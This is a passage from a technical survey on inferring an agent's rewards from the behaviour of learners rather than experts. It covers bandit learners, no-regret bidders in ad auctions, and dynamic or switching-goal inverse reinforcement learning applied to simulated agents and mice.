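Suppose that the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, that β = 1, and that the learner's estimates start at zero. After each round, the learner moves its estimate for the chosen action halfway to the reward it received. Its first choice is random, so it reveals nothing about the learner's goal. If it took A and got an apple, it will take A again 62% of the time if it prefers apples, and 38% of the time if it prefers bananas. These figures don't depend on ε, because the learner reacts to the fruit it got.

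An expert, by contrast, knows ε and chooses accordingly. With ε = 0, it takes the right action 88% of the time, and its two choices are much better evidence than the learner's one reaction. With ε = 0.4, it takes the right action only 60% of the time. With ε = 0.5, the action has no influence on the outcome, so the expert chooses at random regardless of which fruit it prefers. The learner still goes back to an action that happened to produce the fruit it likes, and this superstition reveals its preference. With these numbers, the learner is more informative than the expert when ε exceeds about 0.41.

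Giles and Chan also built an environment in which a Boltzmann-rational expert's behavior cannot distinguish between four candidate reward functions. The candidates were an arbitrary reward function and three versions of it produced by reward shaping. Each keeps its prior probability of 25% when the agent is an expert. When the agent was a learner with β = 5, the posterior probability of its true reward approached 1 within 500 trajectories.

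Shaping does not change the behavior of Jacq and colleagues' learner, which has the exact value of every action. Giles and Chan's learner, however, starts with every estimate at zero and updates only the estimates for actions it has tried. An expert is indifferent between two actions whether both give a reward of 1 or both give −1, but this learner repeats its first action if the rewards are 1 and avoids it if they are −1.

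The extra information therefore depends on knowing the learner's starting estimates. A learner that expected −2 from both actions and got −1 would behave exactly like one that expected 0 and got 1, so an observer who didn't know those estimates couldn't tell the two apart.

### When an expert is more informative

Giles and Chan next used a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two reward cells, each worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, which makes 25 candidate rewards. The agent sometimes slipped sideways. They measured *mutual information*, which is how much, on average, watching the agent reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward. A Q-learning agent was more informative than a Boltzmann-rational expert when β was 2, but less informative when β was 10. One likely reason is that a learner with a high β nearly always does what has worked best so far, so it may settle on one reward cell before it has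 properly explored the other.

When the agents slipped more often, the expert revealed less about its goal and the Q-learner revealed more. Giles and Chan suspect that slipping slowed the Q-learner's progress, so it kept changing its behavior for longer.

Giles and Chan also tested small randomly generated environments with 16 candidate rewards. A single trajectory from the learner was less informative than one from the expert, but 200 from the learner were together more informative than 200 from the expert, and the learner's total usually overtook the expert's within the first 30. They compare the expert to someone who keeps answering the same very informative question, and the learner to someone who gives weaker answers to many different questions.

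An agent's mistakes can be informative even when it isn't learning. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with fixed biases such as optimism and short-sightedness. One of their experiments used a driving simulator with four candidate rewards. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever its reward was, so the observer gained only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats it needed to identify the reward. A car that planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed and merged otherwise, so the observer gained 0.70 nats.

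Whether a learner or an expert reveals more about its goal depends on how much each one's behavior varies with that goal. An expert reveals little when the same behavior is best for many goals. A learner can reveal more if its goal affects how it reacts to the same results, and if the observer sees those reactions before they fade.

### Mistaking a learner for an expert

All of these comparisons assume that the observer has the right model of the agent. Giles and Chan also tested observers with the wrong model. One observer watched Q-learners with β = 2 in the grid world for 181 trajectories, but treated them as experts. The probability it assigned to the true reward barely rose from its prior of 4%. Treating an expert as a learner was about as bad.

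The earliest trajectories misled the observer most, because the learner behaved least like an expert then. Later trajectories were better evidence, but the posterior combines all of them, so the later ones first had to offset the early ones. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record their demonstrations, but the researchers then lose whatever they could have learned from the early attempts.

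An observer with a roughly correct model of learning did much better than one who treated the learner as an expert. Giles and Chan used a family of learners with a parameter λ that ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the agent updates its estimates one step at a time, and at 1 it waits to see the total reward. When the agent's true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a posterior probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches between the assumed and true λ were as harmful as assuming an expert.

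Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that more data doesn't always correct the mistake. They imagine a person playing a bandit through a robot. In each round the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the requests. A simple policy for the robot is to pull the arm the person has requested most often.

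This works well if the person is noisily optimal, meaning that they know which arm is best and request it more often than any other. Their mistakes average out, and the robot's total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. If the person behaves like the two-option agent, who picks the better option 73% of the time and gains 1 point by doing so, Chan and colleagues' bound implies a total loss below 9 points. For anyone who has to learn the arms' rewards from scratch, the loss grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

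The same policy can fail forever if the person is a greedy learner, who always requests the arm with the best average so far. Suppose the person knows that arm B always gives 0.5 points, but doesn't know that arm A gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. They try A once and get 0, so they request B. Once the robot pulls B too, neither of them learns anything more about A. They stay with B and get 0.2 points less per round, on average, than they would from A.

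An observer who counts requests would become increasingly certain that B is the better arm. A noisy expert's mistakes are independent, so they average out over a longer record. This learner's mistakes all come from one unlucky result, and its own choices keep it from discovering that the result was unlucky.

The robot can solve the problem by exploring on the person's behalf, which a passive observer can't do. It never stops trying every arm, but it does so less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most often. The average reward the person has seen from each arm then approaches its true value. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other.

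### A bad strategy that reveals every reward

Some learners make their goals easy to infer because they learn badly. Suppose every arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. A person who follows *win-stay-lose-shift* requests the same arm again after a 1 and switches to a random other arm after a 0. This is a poor strategy because, with two arms that give a 1 90% and 50% of the time, the person would spend a sixth of all rounds on the worse arm, however long they played.

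But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each request. If the robot pulled the third arm and the person requests it again, the reward was 1, and any other request means it was 0. The robot therefore has the same information as if it saw the rewards itself, and can follow the best known bandit strategy while the person keeps switching. In a simulated game with four arms and 50 rounds, the pair scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always pulling the best arm. The best unassisted strategy that Chan and colleagues tested fell short by 3.2 points.

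They also tested observers who only watch. After five choices, they scored each observer by the log of its posterior density at the true rewards. A score of 0 is no better than the prior, and a negative score is worse.

| Agent's strategy | Observer knows the strategy | Observer assumes a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Gittins index (the optimal strategy if later rewards count for less) | 0.94 | 0.20 |
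| ε-greedy (usually picks the best average so far, otherwise a random arm) | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit (a model of human play) | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm with the probability that it is best, given the results so far) | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Noisy expert | not applicable | 1.55 |

The expert revealed more about its goal than any of the learners. It knew the best arm from the first round, whereas the learners had hardly begun to learn, and the observer couldn't see the results of their choices. In Giles and Chan's experiments, the observer did see the outcomes and only had to infer how much the agent liked them. The learners here also differed widely in how much they revealed. Thompson sampling adds so much randomness that five choices revealed almost nothing, even to an observer who knew the strategy.

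A wrong model of learning did more damage in this work than in Giles and Chan's. A robot trained to assist ε-greedy players increased their reward by 2.13 points over 50 rounds, while one trained to assist noisy experts reduced it by 3.95. Robots trained for each of the other four learning strategies also reduced it. Giles and Chan had changed one parameter within a single family of learners, whereas these robots were trained for an entirely different strategy. However, a robot trained for the wrong strategy could still help, as the one trained for ε-greedy players did with players who used win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit.

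### How much worse is the second-best arm?

The noisy expert's advantage after five choices would not last if we observed more of them. When it slips, it is equally likely to pick any arm, so its choices, like a flawless expert's, show only which arm is best. Some learners' choices also show how much better that arm is than the others, as Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

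They consider a learner that tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward is at least 2√(2 ln T / t) below the best arm's, where T is the planned total number of pulls and t is the number of pulls of each remaining arm so far. An observer who knows this rule can infer the difference from when the learner drops the arm. If T is 10,000 and the learner drops an arm after 300 pulls of each remaining arm, that arm is worse by about 0.50. If it takes 1,200 pulls, the difference is about 0.25. An observer who knows the form of the rule but not its constant can still recover the ratios between such differences.

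A learner can eventually do well without its choices revealing anything about the sizes of the rewards. For example, it might try arms at random for a fixed period and then commit to the one with the best average. The timing of this switch never depends on the sizes of the rewards.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every learning strategy. If the learner is expected to try an inferior arm n times, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) in estimating that arm's reward. Efficient learners soon abandon inferior arms, so n grows only as the logarithm of the total number of pulls. Halving the limit could therefore require watching a trillion pulls instead of a thousand. A learner that spends more pulls on inferior arms is easier to learn from, but it also earns less reward.

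An observer of a bandit learner's choices also learns about the rewards only through the learner's beliefs about them. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover those beliefs. If a learner randomizes in a known way, its probability of picking each arm shows how much better it thinks one arm is than another. In their simulations, the method still worked when the assumption about how the learner randomizes was moderately wrong. Like LOGEL, it breaks down once the learner settles on one arm. For the greedy player stuck on arm B, the most an observer could recover is the player's mistaken belief that A is worse.

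### People who are still learning

The tests of reward inference above used learners whose rules the researchers had written themselves, and mostly small environments. These tests are hard to repeat with people because, as Giles and Chan point out, scoring an inference requires knowing the person's true reward function and learning rule, which nobody has access to.

When researchers set the rewards, experiments can still show how people learn. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six simulated slot machines for 30 pulls at a time, both alone and with suggestions from various algorithms. Playing alone, people did about as well as a standard bandit algorithm, but not all of them learned the same way. One group explored widely at first and then stuck with what had worked, while the other explored at the same rate throughout.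 An observer who assumed that everyone followed one learning rule would be wrong about at least one group.

The suggestions also affected how people learned. Players switched to a suggested machine only about once in 30 pulls, but the suggestions influenced which machines they chose later. An observer who helps a learner while trying to infer the learner's goal therefore changes the behavior that the observer uses as evidence. Pandya and colleagues studied assistance and did not try to infer anyone's rewards.

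Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, applied inference of this kind to real decisions about who receives a donated liver. They modelled the decision-makers as learners whose knowledge of transplantation changes over time, and estimated how their priorities changed with it. They also used simulated data, and the right answer is known only for that data.

Another approach is to estimate the learning rule from people's behavior. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) fits a model of how people's understanding of an unfamiliar robot develops as they first try to steer it, choosing the version that makes their recorded actions most probable. The observer doesn't need to know the learning rule in advance, but must still assume how a person's understanding at any moment leads to action.

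## What can be inferred when the learning rule is unknown?

An observer often can't tell how an agent learns, but may still be confident that it won't keep making the same serious mistake forever. The observer can state this assumption precisely using *regret*, the difference between the total reward the agent received over some period and what it would have received by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight.

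Suppose option A always gives 1 point and option B always gives 0.4. A learner that picks B three times and then A seven times earns 8.2 points. Picking A every time would have earned 10, so the learner's total regret is 1.8 points, or 0.18 per round. If it never picks B again, its total regret stays at 1.8 and its average regret falls to 0.018 after 100 rounds. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret goes to zero in the long run. This means its total regret after T rounds has an upper limit, f(T), that grows more slowly than T.

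Many learning rules meet this condition. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several, including *exponential weights*, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its total past payoff grows. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.017, however the payoffs change from round to round. For a variant designed for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took, the limit is about 0.03. The greedy player in the assistive bandit does not meet the condition, because it can stay on the worse arm forever.

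### Values that could explain an advertiser's bids

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used regret to infer how much each advertiser on a search engine values a click. Earlier methods assumed that the advertisers had reached an equilibrium, in which each one's bid is the best response to the others'. Nekipelov and colleagues doubted that this was realistic in a market where new campaigns start every day, so they assumed only that each advertiser's regret was small.

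Search engines commonly sell ad positions through a *generalized second-price auction* (GSP). Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine ranks the ads by bid, adjusted by a score for each advertiser. Ads in higher positions get more clicks. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Its profit is the number of clicks times v, its value per click, minus its total payment.

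The search engine doesn't know v, but it does know everyone's bids. It can therefore calculate how many clicks an advertiser would have received from any other bid, and at what cost. Suppose that the results for three possible bids are the same every day:

| Bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | $70 |
| Medium | 100 | $100 |
| High | 120 | $150 |

Suppose an advertiser makes the medium bid every day. The medium bid brings 20 more clicks a day than the low bid and costs $30 more, or $1.50 per extra click. The high bid would bring another 20 clicks for another $50, or $2.50 each. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $1.50 and $2.50 to it. If the observer allows for regret of up to $5 per day, the range widens to between $1.25 and $2.75.

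In general, let ΔP(b′) be the change in average clicks, and ΔC(b′) the change in average cost, if the advertiser had always bid b′ instead of what it did bid. A value v and a regret ε are consistent with the advertiser's history if

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every alternative bid } b'.$$

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all consistent pairs (v, ε) the *rationalizable set*. On a graph of v against ε, each alternative bid limits the consistent pairs to one side of a straight line, and the rationalizable set is the region where all these half-planes overlap. An overlap of half-planes is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The possible values at any given level of regret therefore form a single interval, and the observer only has to find its two ends. In games where the agent's private goal enters its payoff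 in a more complicated way, the set can have any shape.

A second advertiser alternates between the low and the high bid. On average, it gets 100 clicks per day for $110, while the medium bid would have brought the same number for $100. Its regret is therefore at least $10 per day, whatever a click is worth to it. If its regret is exactly $10, a click could be worth anything from $1.50 to $2.50.

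To choose one value, Nekipelov and colleagues minimize *relative* regret, which is the share of the best fixed bid's profit that the advertiser missed. If a click is worth $1.50 to the second advertiser, the best fixed bid would have earned $50 per day, and the advertiser missed 20% of it. If a click is worth $2.50, the best fixed bid would have earned $150 per day, and the advertiser missed only 7% of it, so minimizing relative regret gives $2.50. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, point out that this criterion favors larger values. They minimize absolute regret instead, but in this example it is the same for every value in the range, so minimizing it doesn't identify a single value.

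Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision only slightly. Under mild conditions, the error in estimating the rationalizable set from N sampled auctions shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^⅓, compared with N^−⅓ for an earlier method that assumed equilibrium.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing. All nine came from one industry and changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, so they were probably using algorithms. Each had many *listings*, which are pairs of an ad and a keyword. For almost 30% of the listings, some value explained the bids with practically no regret. Regret can be negative, because an advertiser who changes its bid at the right moments can do better than any fixed bid. For the other listings, the smallest relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which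 the researchers interpreted as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. The average bid was about 60% of the inferred value.

These results are plausible, since bidding below one's value is often profitable in this kind of auction. But nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to them, so the data could not show whether the inferred values were right.

### Bidders whose values were known

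In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) tested the method on people whose values they had assigned. They had 120 participants play in groups of five, with each group bidding in 1,500 simulated ad auctions over 25 minutes. Within each group, they randomly assigned the five players values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click, one to each player. Half the groups played under GSP rules and half under *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rules, which set payments so that bidding one's true value is always the best strategy.

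The players never settled into an equilibrium. They kept changing their bids, and did so more often as the game went on, even under the VCG rules. Their regret did fall, however, and in the last minutes it was around 15% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each game as a learning phase. For each player, they then found the value that gave the smallest absolute regret over the second half, and compared it with estimates from methods that assume equilibrium:

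| Auction rules | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.38% |
| GSP | Smallest regret | 25.51% |
| GSP | Best response to the other players' bids | 28.94% |
| GSP | Equilibrium of a single auction | 30.60% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, given as percentages of the true value. Only the difference between the first and last GSP methods was statistically significant at the 5% level. The regret method thus did at least as well as the other methods while assuming less, which was Nisan and Noti's main conclusion.

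None of the methods was very accurate, though. Guessing the middle value of 33 coins for every player would have given an error of about 31% by the same measure, and guessing 28.5 would have given about 27%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these guesses rely on knowing the five possible values, whereas the regret method searched every whole number from 1 to 60. The regret estimates also rose with the true values on average, so they contained some information about who valued clicks more, but they were too imprecise to be of much use for judging any one player's value.

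The errors were largest for the players with the lowest values. Under the VCG rules, the regret method's error was about 40% for players with a value of 21 and 13% for those with a value of 45. Under the GSP rules, it overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. Players with low values should have accepted the worst ad positions, but many kept bidding too much to try to win better ones. The lowest-value players lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while the highest-value players lost less than 6%. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so differences in the players' characters can't explain this pattern.

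Jalaly and colleagues blamed the poor results for low values on the use of relative regret. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 version of the study minimizes absolute regret and the overestimates remain. More fundamentally, any method of this kind selects the goal that makes the agent's behavior look most successful. If a player pursues a goal badly, the method may infer a different goal that the same behavior would have served better. For the same reason, as Jalaly and colleagues note in their study of real-estate agents bidding for ads, the inferred regret is only a lower limit on the agent's true regret.

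Nisan and Noti improved the estimates significantly by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. Hartline reports that in several experiments, a later version of this idea predicted people's values better than classical methods did.

Hartline also describes how to narrow the rationalizable set by assuming low *swap regret*. Suppose an advertiser bids high at weekends and low on weekdays. Ordinary regret compares its profit with what it would have earned from a single bid all week. Swap regret also compares that profit with what the advertiser would have earned by replacing only its high bids, or only its low ones. These extra comparisons add inequalities, which can rule out values that ordinary regret allows. But the observer has to assume more about how well the agent learns.

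Both kinds of inference require the observer to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An observer that doesn't know this can estimate it from the rounds in which the agent took those other actions, giving more weight to actions the agent was less likely to take. According to Hartline, this works if the agent explores enough and the observer knows the agent's exploration probabilities.

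### Copying the learner's last action

In an auction, the observer has to find only one unknown number for each bidder, because the rules determine the rest of the payoff. Most goals are more complex. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that may have a separate unknown reward for every action, such as a person still learning which kinds of film they like. The observer sees the agent's choices but not its rewards, and estimates the reward function after every round.

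If the observer only wants to find good actions, it can simply copy. In each round, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last and 0 to everything else, so the best action under its estimate is the learner's last action. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The observer's first choice is a guess, which costs it at most 1. From then on it makes the learner's choices one round late, so it loses what the learner lost. The total loss is therefore at most

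$$1 + f(T),$$

where f(T) is the limit on the learner's regret. For the exponential-weights learner with two actions, this comes to about 168 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.017 per round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar limit, with the 1 replaced by the number of situations, for an observer who copies the learner's last action in each situation separately.

An observer who has to give a single answer at the end can name the action the learner took most often. With k actions, the learner must have taken that one at least T/k times. If its reward were more than k f(T)/T below the best, those choices alone would have pushed the learner's total regret above f(T), so the gap can't be larger than that. For the exponential-weights learner, the gap is at most 0.033. Counting choices misled the observer of the greedy player, but it works here because a no-regret learner can't keep taking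 a clearly worse action forever.

### Why copying doesn't reveal the whole goal

Copying the learner gives the observer a good action but doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find this out for every no-regret learner.

Their proof uses an agent that takes the first action every time. With two actions, consider two possible reward functions:

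- Only the first action pays, so the rewards are 1 and 0.
- Both actions pay equally, so the rewards are ½ and ½.

If an agent always takes the first of two actions, its regret is zero when the rewards are (1, 0), because the first action is best, and also when they are (½, ½), because the actions are equally good. Its behavior is the same in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate for both. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, so the estimate must be at least 0.35 away from one of them, however many rounds are observed.

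The same argument works with any number of actions. It also rules out guarantees for the easier task of predicting how a Boltzmann-rational agent with the same rewards would behave. With β = 1, such an agent would take the first action 73% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second. This ambiguity matters more than the unknown level of reward in earlier examples, because both reward functions add up to 1 but differ in how much the agent prefers one action to another.

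The agent in the proof never seems to learn, and a no-regret learner can behave this way if it happens to start with the best action. The theorem therefore concerns what an observer can guarantee for all no-regret learners. Particular learners may reveal much more, as Guo and colleagues' arm-dropping learner does if the observer knows its rule.

An observer can also learn more if the costs of the agent's options change. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that chooses between options whose costs vary from round to round. Both the agent and the observer see the costs, but only the agent sees the rewards. If the agent regularly pays 0.3 more for A than it would have paid for B, then A is probably worth at least 0.3 more to it than B.

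Copying the agent's last choice no longer works here, because the best option may change whenever the costs do. Instead, the observer keeps track of every combination of values that is consistent with the agent's choices so far and with the limit on its regret. In each round it picks the option that is best under the largest share of these combinations. If the agent picks something else, the observer can usually rule out some of them. Alaei and colleagues prove that the observer's own total regret is at most of the order of

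$$k^4\,(f(T)+1)\,\log T.$$

This grows more slowly than T for many learners, so the observer eventually chooses about as well as the agent without ever seeing a reward. But the factor k⁴ is 10,000 with ten options, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful until the record is very long. It also covers only choices at the costs that occur. If A and B always cost the same, the agent's choices won't show how much more it would have paid for the one it prefers.

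### Learners that keep making mistakes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a stronger result for learners that gradually become Boltzmann-rational. Such a learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on its own estimates of the rewards. They don't specify how the learner forms its estimates, but they require the estimates to improve. The sum of its estimation errors over the first t rounds must be at most g(t), where g(t) grows more slowly than t.

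The observer's method is to act as if the learner had followed the same policy all along. It calculates the share p_t(a) of past rounds in which the learner took each action, and then inverts the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice:

$$\hat R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a'} \ln p_t(a')\Bigr) + \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

Here σ is the sum of all the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is known because behavior reveals only the differences between rewards. If β = 1 and the learner has taken two actions 73% and 27% of the time, the method correctly gives the first action a reward 1 higher than the second's.

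The same assumption misled Giles and Chan's observer. Here, however, the early choices do less and less damage as the record grows, because they make up a shrinking share of it. Once the learner has taken every action at least once, the largest error in any estimated reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\bigl(2k(T-1)/\delta\bigr)}{t-1}} + \frac{g(t-1)}{t-1}\right]$$

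for every round t up to T, with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term in the brackets comes from chance, since the observer has only a limited sample of the learner's choices. The second comes from the learner's own errors while it was learning. Both shrink as t grows.

The factor κ_t is the rarest action's share of past choices or its true long-run probability, whichever is smaller. It matters because the method takes logarithms of the action probabilities, and the same error changes a logarithm more when the probability is small. If an action's true probability is 50% and the observer's estimate is half a percentage point too high, the logarithm is off by 0.01. If the true probability is 1%, that error puts the logarithm off by 0.41. If an action has never occurred, the logarithm of its observed share is minus infinity, so the guarantee doesn't start until the learner has tried every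 action. With many actions, that may take a long time.

The guarantee is fairly weak even in a simple case. For two actions whose true rewards differ by 1 and that are chosen 73% and 27% of the time, with g(t) = √t and δ = 0.05, the error bound is still about 0.42 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.05 after a million. Almost all of the bound comes from chance rather than the learner's early errors. A more reliable agent, with β = 5, takes the worse action less than 1% of the time, and the chance term is about eight times as large.

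A Boltzmann-rational learner with a fixed β reveals its goal because it never stops making mistakes. Even after it knows every reward exactly, it takes the worse of the two actions 27% of the time, so its average regret stays at 0.27 and it is not a no-regret learner. An observer can infer how much reward each mistake loses from how often the learner makes it.

The result extends to agents that face many situations, with less weight on errors in situations the agent rarely visits. The observer then recovers the long-run value of each action if it knows the sum of these values in each situation. Knowing these sums provides the one number per situation that Cao and colleagues showed behavior can't determine.

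Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a better method exists for predicting a Boltzmann-rational agent's behavior. They measure the error in each round by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true policy from the one that the observer's estimate implies. For a single situation, they think the total error over T rounds can be kept to the order of β√(kT). For many situations, they expect a similar limit that also depends on the number of situations. Neither limit contains κ_t, so rare actions would be less of a problem. This seems plausible because the divergence gives little weight to actions that the observer expects to be rare. A proof would also show that the observer's loss is limited when it takes the actions that look best under its estimate.

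The work leaves open whether its limits are the best possible and whether its results hold when rewards are random. It is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well averaging performs with real learners.

### The assumption of a fixed reward

All these results assume that the true reward stays the same while the agent learns. Alaei and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for advertisers, whose profit per sale usually changes slowly. Nekipelov and colleagues are less sure that it holds for a few Bing listings where the average bid was higher than the inferred value. They suggest that a shock to the market may have changed what a click was worth during the week.

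The advertiser who alternates between low and high bids shows how misleading it can be to assume a fixed value. Suppose a click is worth $1 to it on low-bid days and $3 on high-bid days. It then makes the best possible bid every day. An observer who assumes a fixed value would conclude that the advertiser wastes at least $10 per day. By minimizing relative regret, the observer would estimate the value of a click at $2.50, which is wrong every day.

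## How can a changing reward be inferred?

If the reward can change at every step, an observer can explain almost any behavior. Suppose the two-option agent picks A, then B, then B again. A reward that favors A at the first choice and B at the next two fits perfectly, but the observer could fit any other sequence just as well. None of these rewards helps the observer predict the next choice.

Knowing the agent's exact policy at every step doesn't solve the problem. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a version of Cao and colleagues' formula in which the reward and the policy both vary over time. With β = 1, it is

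$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a].$$

If the reward can change at every step, behavior leaves one number, ν, undetermined for each situation at each step, rather than one per situation. In a grid with 25 cells and five actions, that is 1,250 undetermined numbers over 50 steps. A fixed reward has only 125 unknown numbers, while the 50 policies supply 5,000, so most sequences of policies fit no fixed reward. Behavior can therefore rule out a fixed goal, but any behavior is consistent with a goal that may have changed at any time.

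The difficulty mostly disappears if the observer knows when the reward changed. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, estimate a separate reward for each part of a simulated snake's path as it chases successive targets, but they supply the times at which the target moved. An observer who doesn't know these times has to restrict how the reward can change, for example by assuming that it changes smoothly, switches among a few possibilities, or changes as rarely as the behavior allows.

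### Goals that change smoothly

A thirsty mouse enters a maze to find water, and after a while it heads home. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe such an animal with a few *goal maps*. Each map u assigns a fixed reward to every place, and the mouse's reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \epsilon_{k,t} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

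The maps never change, but their weights α drift by a small random amount at each step. With 25 places, 50 steps and two maps, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,250 to 150.

The observer fits the model by alternately adjusting the maps and the weights to make the observed actions probable, with a penalty for abrupt changes in the weights. In Ashwood and colleagues' simulation, σ² was 1/128, so the penalty for moving a weight by 1 was 64 nats if the change happened in a single step, but only about 2.6 if it was spread evenly over 25 steps. The observer will therefore infer a sudden change only if the evidence for it is very strong.

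The model also assumes that, at each step, the agent acts as if its current reward will last forever. An animal that expects to be thirsty later may move closer to water, and someone using this model would infer that it already wants to drink. Shehab and colleagues' formula instead assumes that the agent knows in advance how its reward will change.

In the simulation, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid first wanted water and then to go home. Ashwood and colleagues accurately recovered both maps and the changing weights from 160 trajectories of 50 steps each. The method needs this many trajectories because a single decision may give no information about which goal is active. It also gives all trajectories the same weights at each time step, so it assumes that the agent's goals change on the same schedule every time.

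Ashwood and colleagues then turned to recordings of two groups of ten mice that had roamed a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. The experimenters had restricted the first group's water and put a water port at the end of one passage. The second group had its usual water and no port. Because the mice's paths varied a great deal, Ashwood's team used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories from the first group and 207 from the second. They fitted the model to 80% of each set and tested it on the rest.

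For the thirsty mice, the model found a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding place at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map that assigned reward to many parts of the labyrinth but not to the home port. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted the held-out trajectories much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward.

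A model with a fixed reward for each place was easy to beat. The mice started each trajectory at home, left, and tended to come back later. Such a model has to predict the same behavior whenever the mouse is in the same place, so home can't be worth leaving at the start and worth returning to at the end.

### Goals that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that the agent has exactly one of K goals at any moment and sometimes switches. Their method, *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, treats the current goal z as hidden and gives it a fixed table of switching probabilities:

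$$P(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i) = \Lambda_{ij}, \qquad P(a_t \mid s_t, z_t = i) = \pi_{r_i}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here π with the subscript rᵢ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the reward rᵢ.

The two-option agent shows how the table restricts the explanation. Suppose the agent prefers either A or B and changes its preference with probability 0.05 after each choice. If it picks B once in the middle of a long run of As, the observer can explain this as a slip or as two switches, one to B and one back. The slip is about 130 times as likely. If it picks B six times in a row, six slips and two switches are about equally likely. If it picks B ten times in a row, two switches are about 60 times as likely as ten slips.

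In practice, the observer must also estimate the rewards and the switching probabilities. It does this with *expectation-maximization*, which starts from a guess and alternates between two calculations. The first uses the whole trajectory to calculate how probable each goal was at each step. The second re-estimates each reward from all the actions, giving more weight to those the agent probably took in pursuit of that goal, and updates the switching probabilities in the same way. The goals may switch at different times in different trajectories.

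Zhu and colleagues compared this switching model with dynamic IRL on a 5 × 5 grid, where a simulated agent had two goals: reaching a destination and returning to its starting point. Each time it hit a barrier, it had a 30% chance of switching goals. Given 1,024 trajectories, the switching model predicted held-out behavior better and accurately estimated the probability at each step that the agent had given up on the destination. However, it already had an advantage when both methods were limited to one goal, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the way it solves for the reward. Dynamic IRL was also better at recovering the goal of reaching the destination. At its best setting, its error in the recovered policy's value was 2.97, compared with 5.58 for the switching model.

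The switching model also did better on the mouse trajectories that Ashwood and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues conclude that natural goals probably change in steps rather than smoothly.

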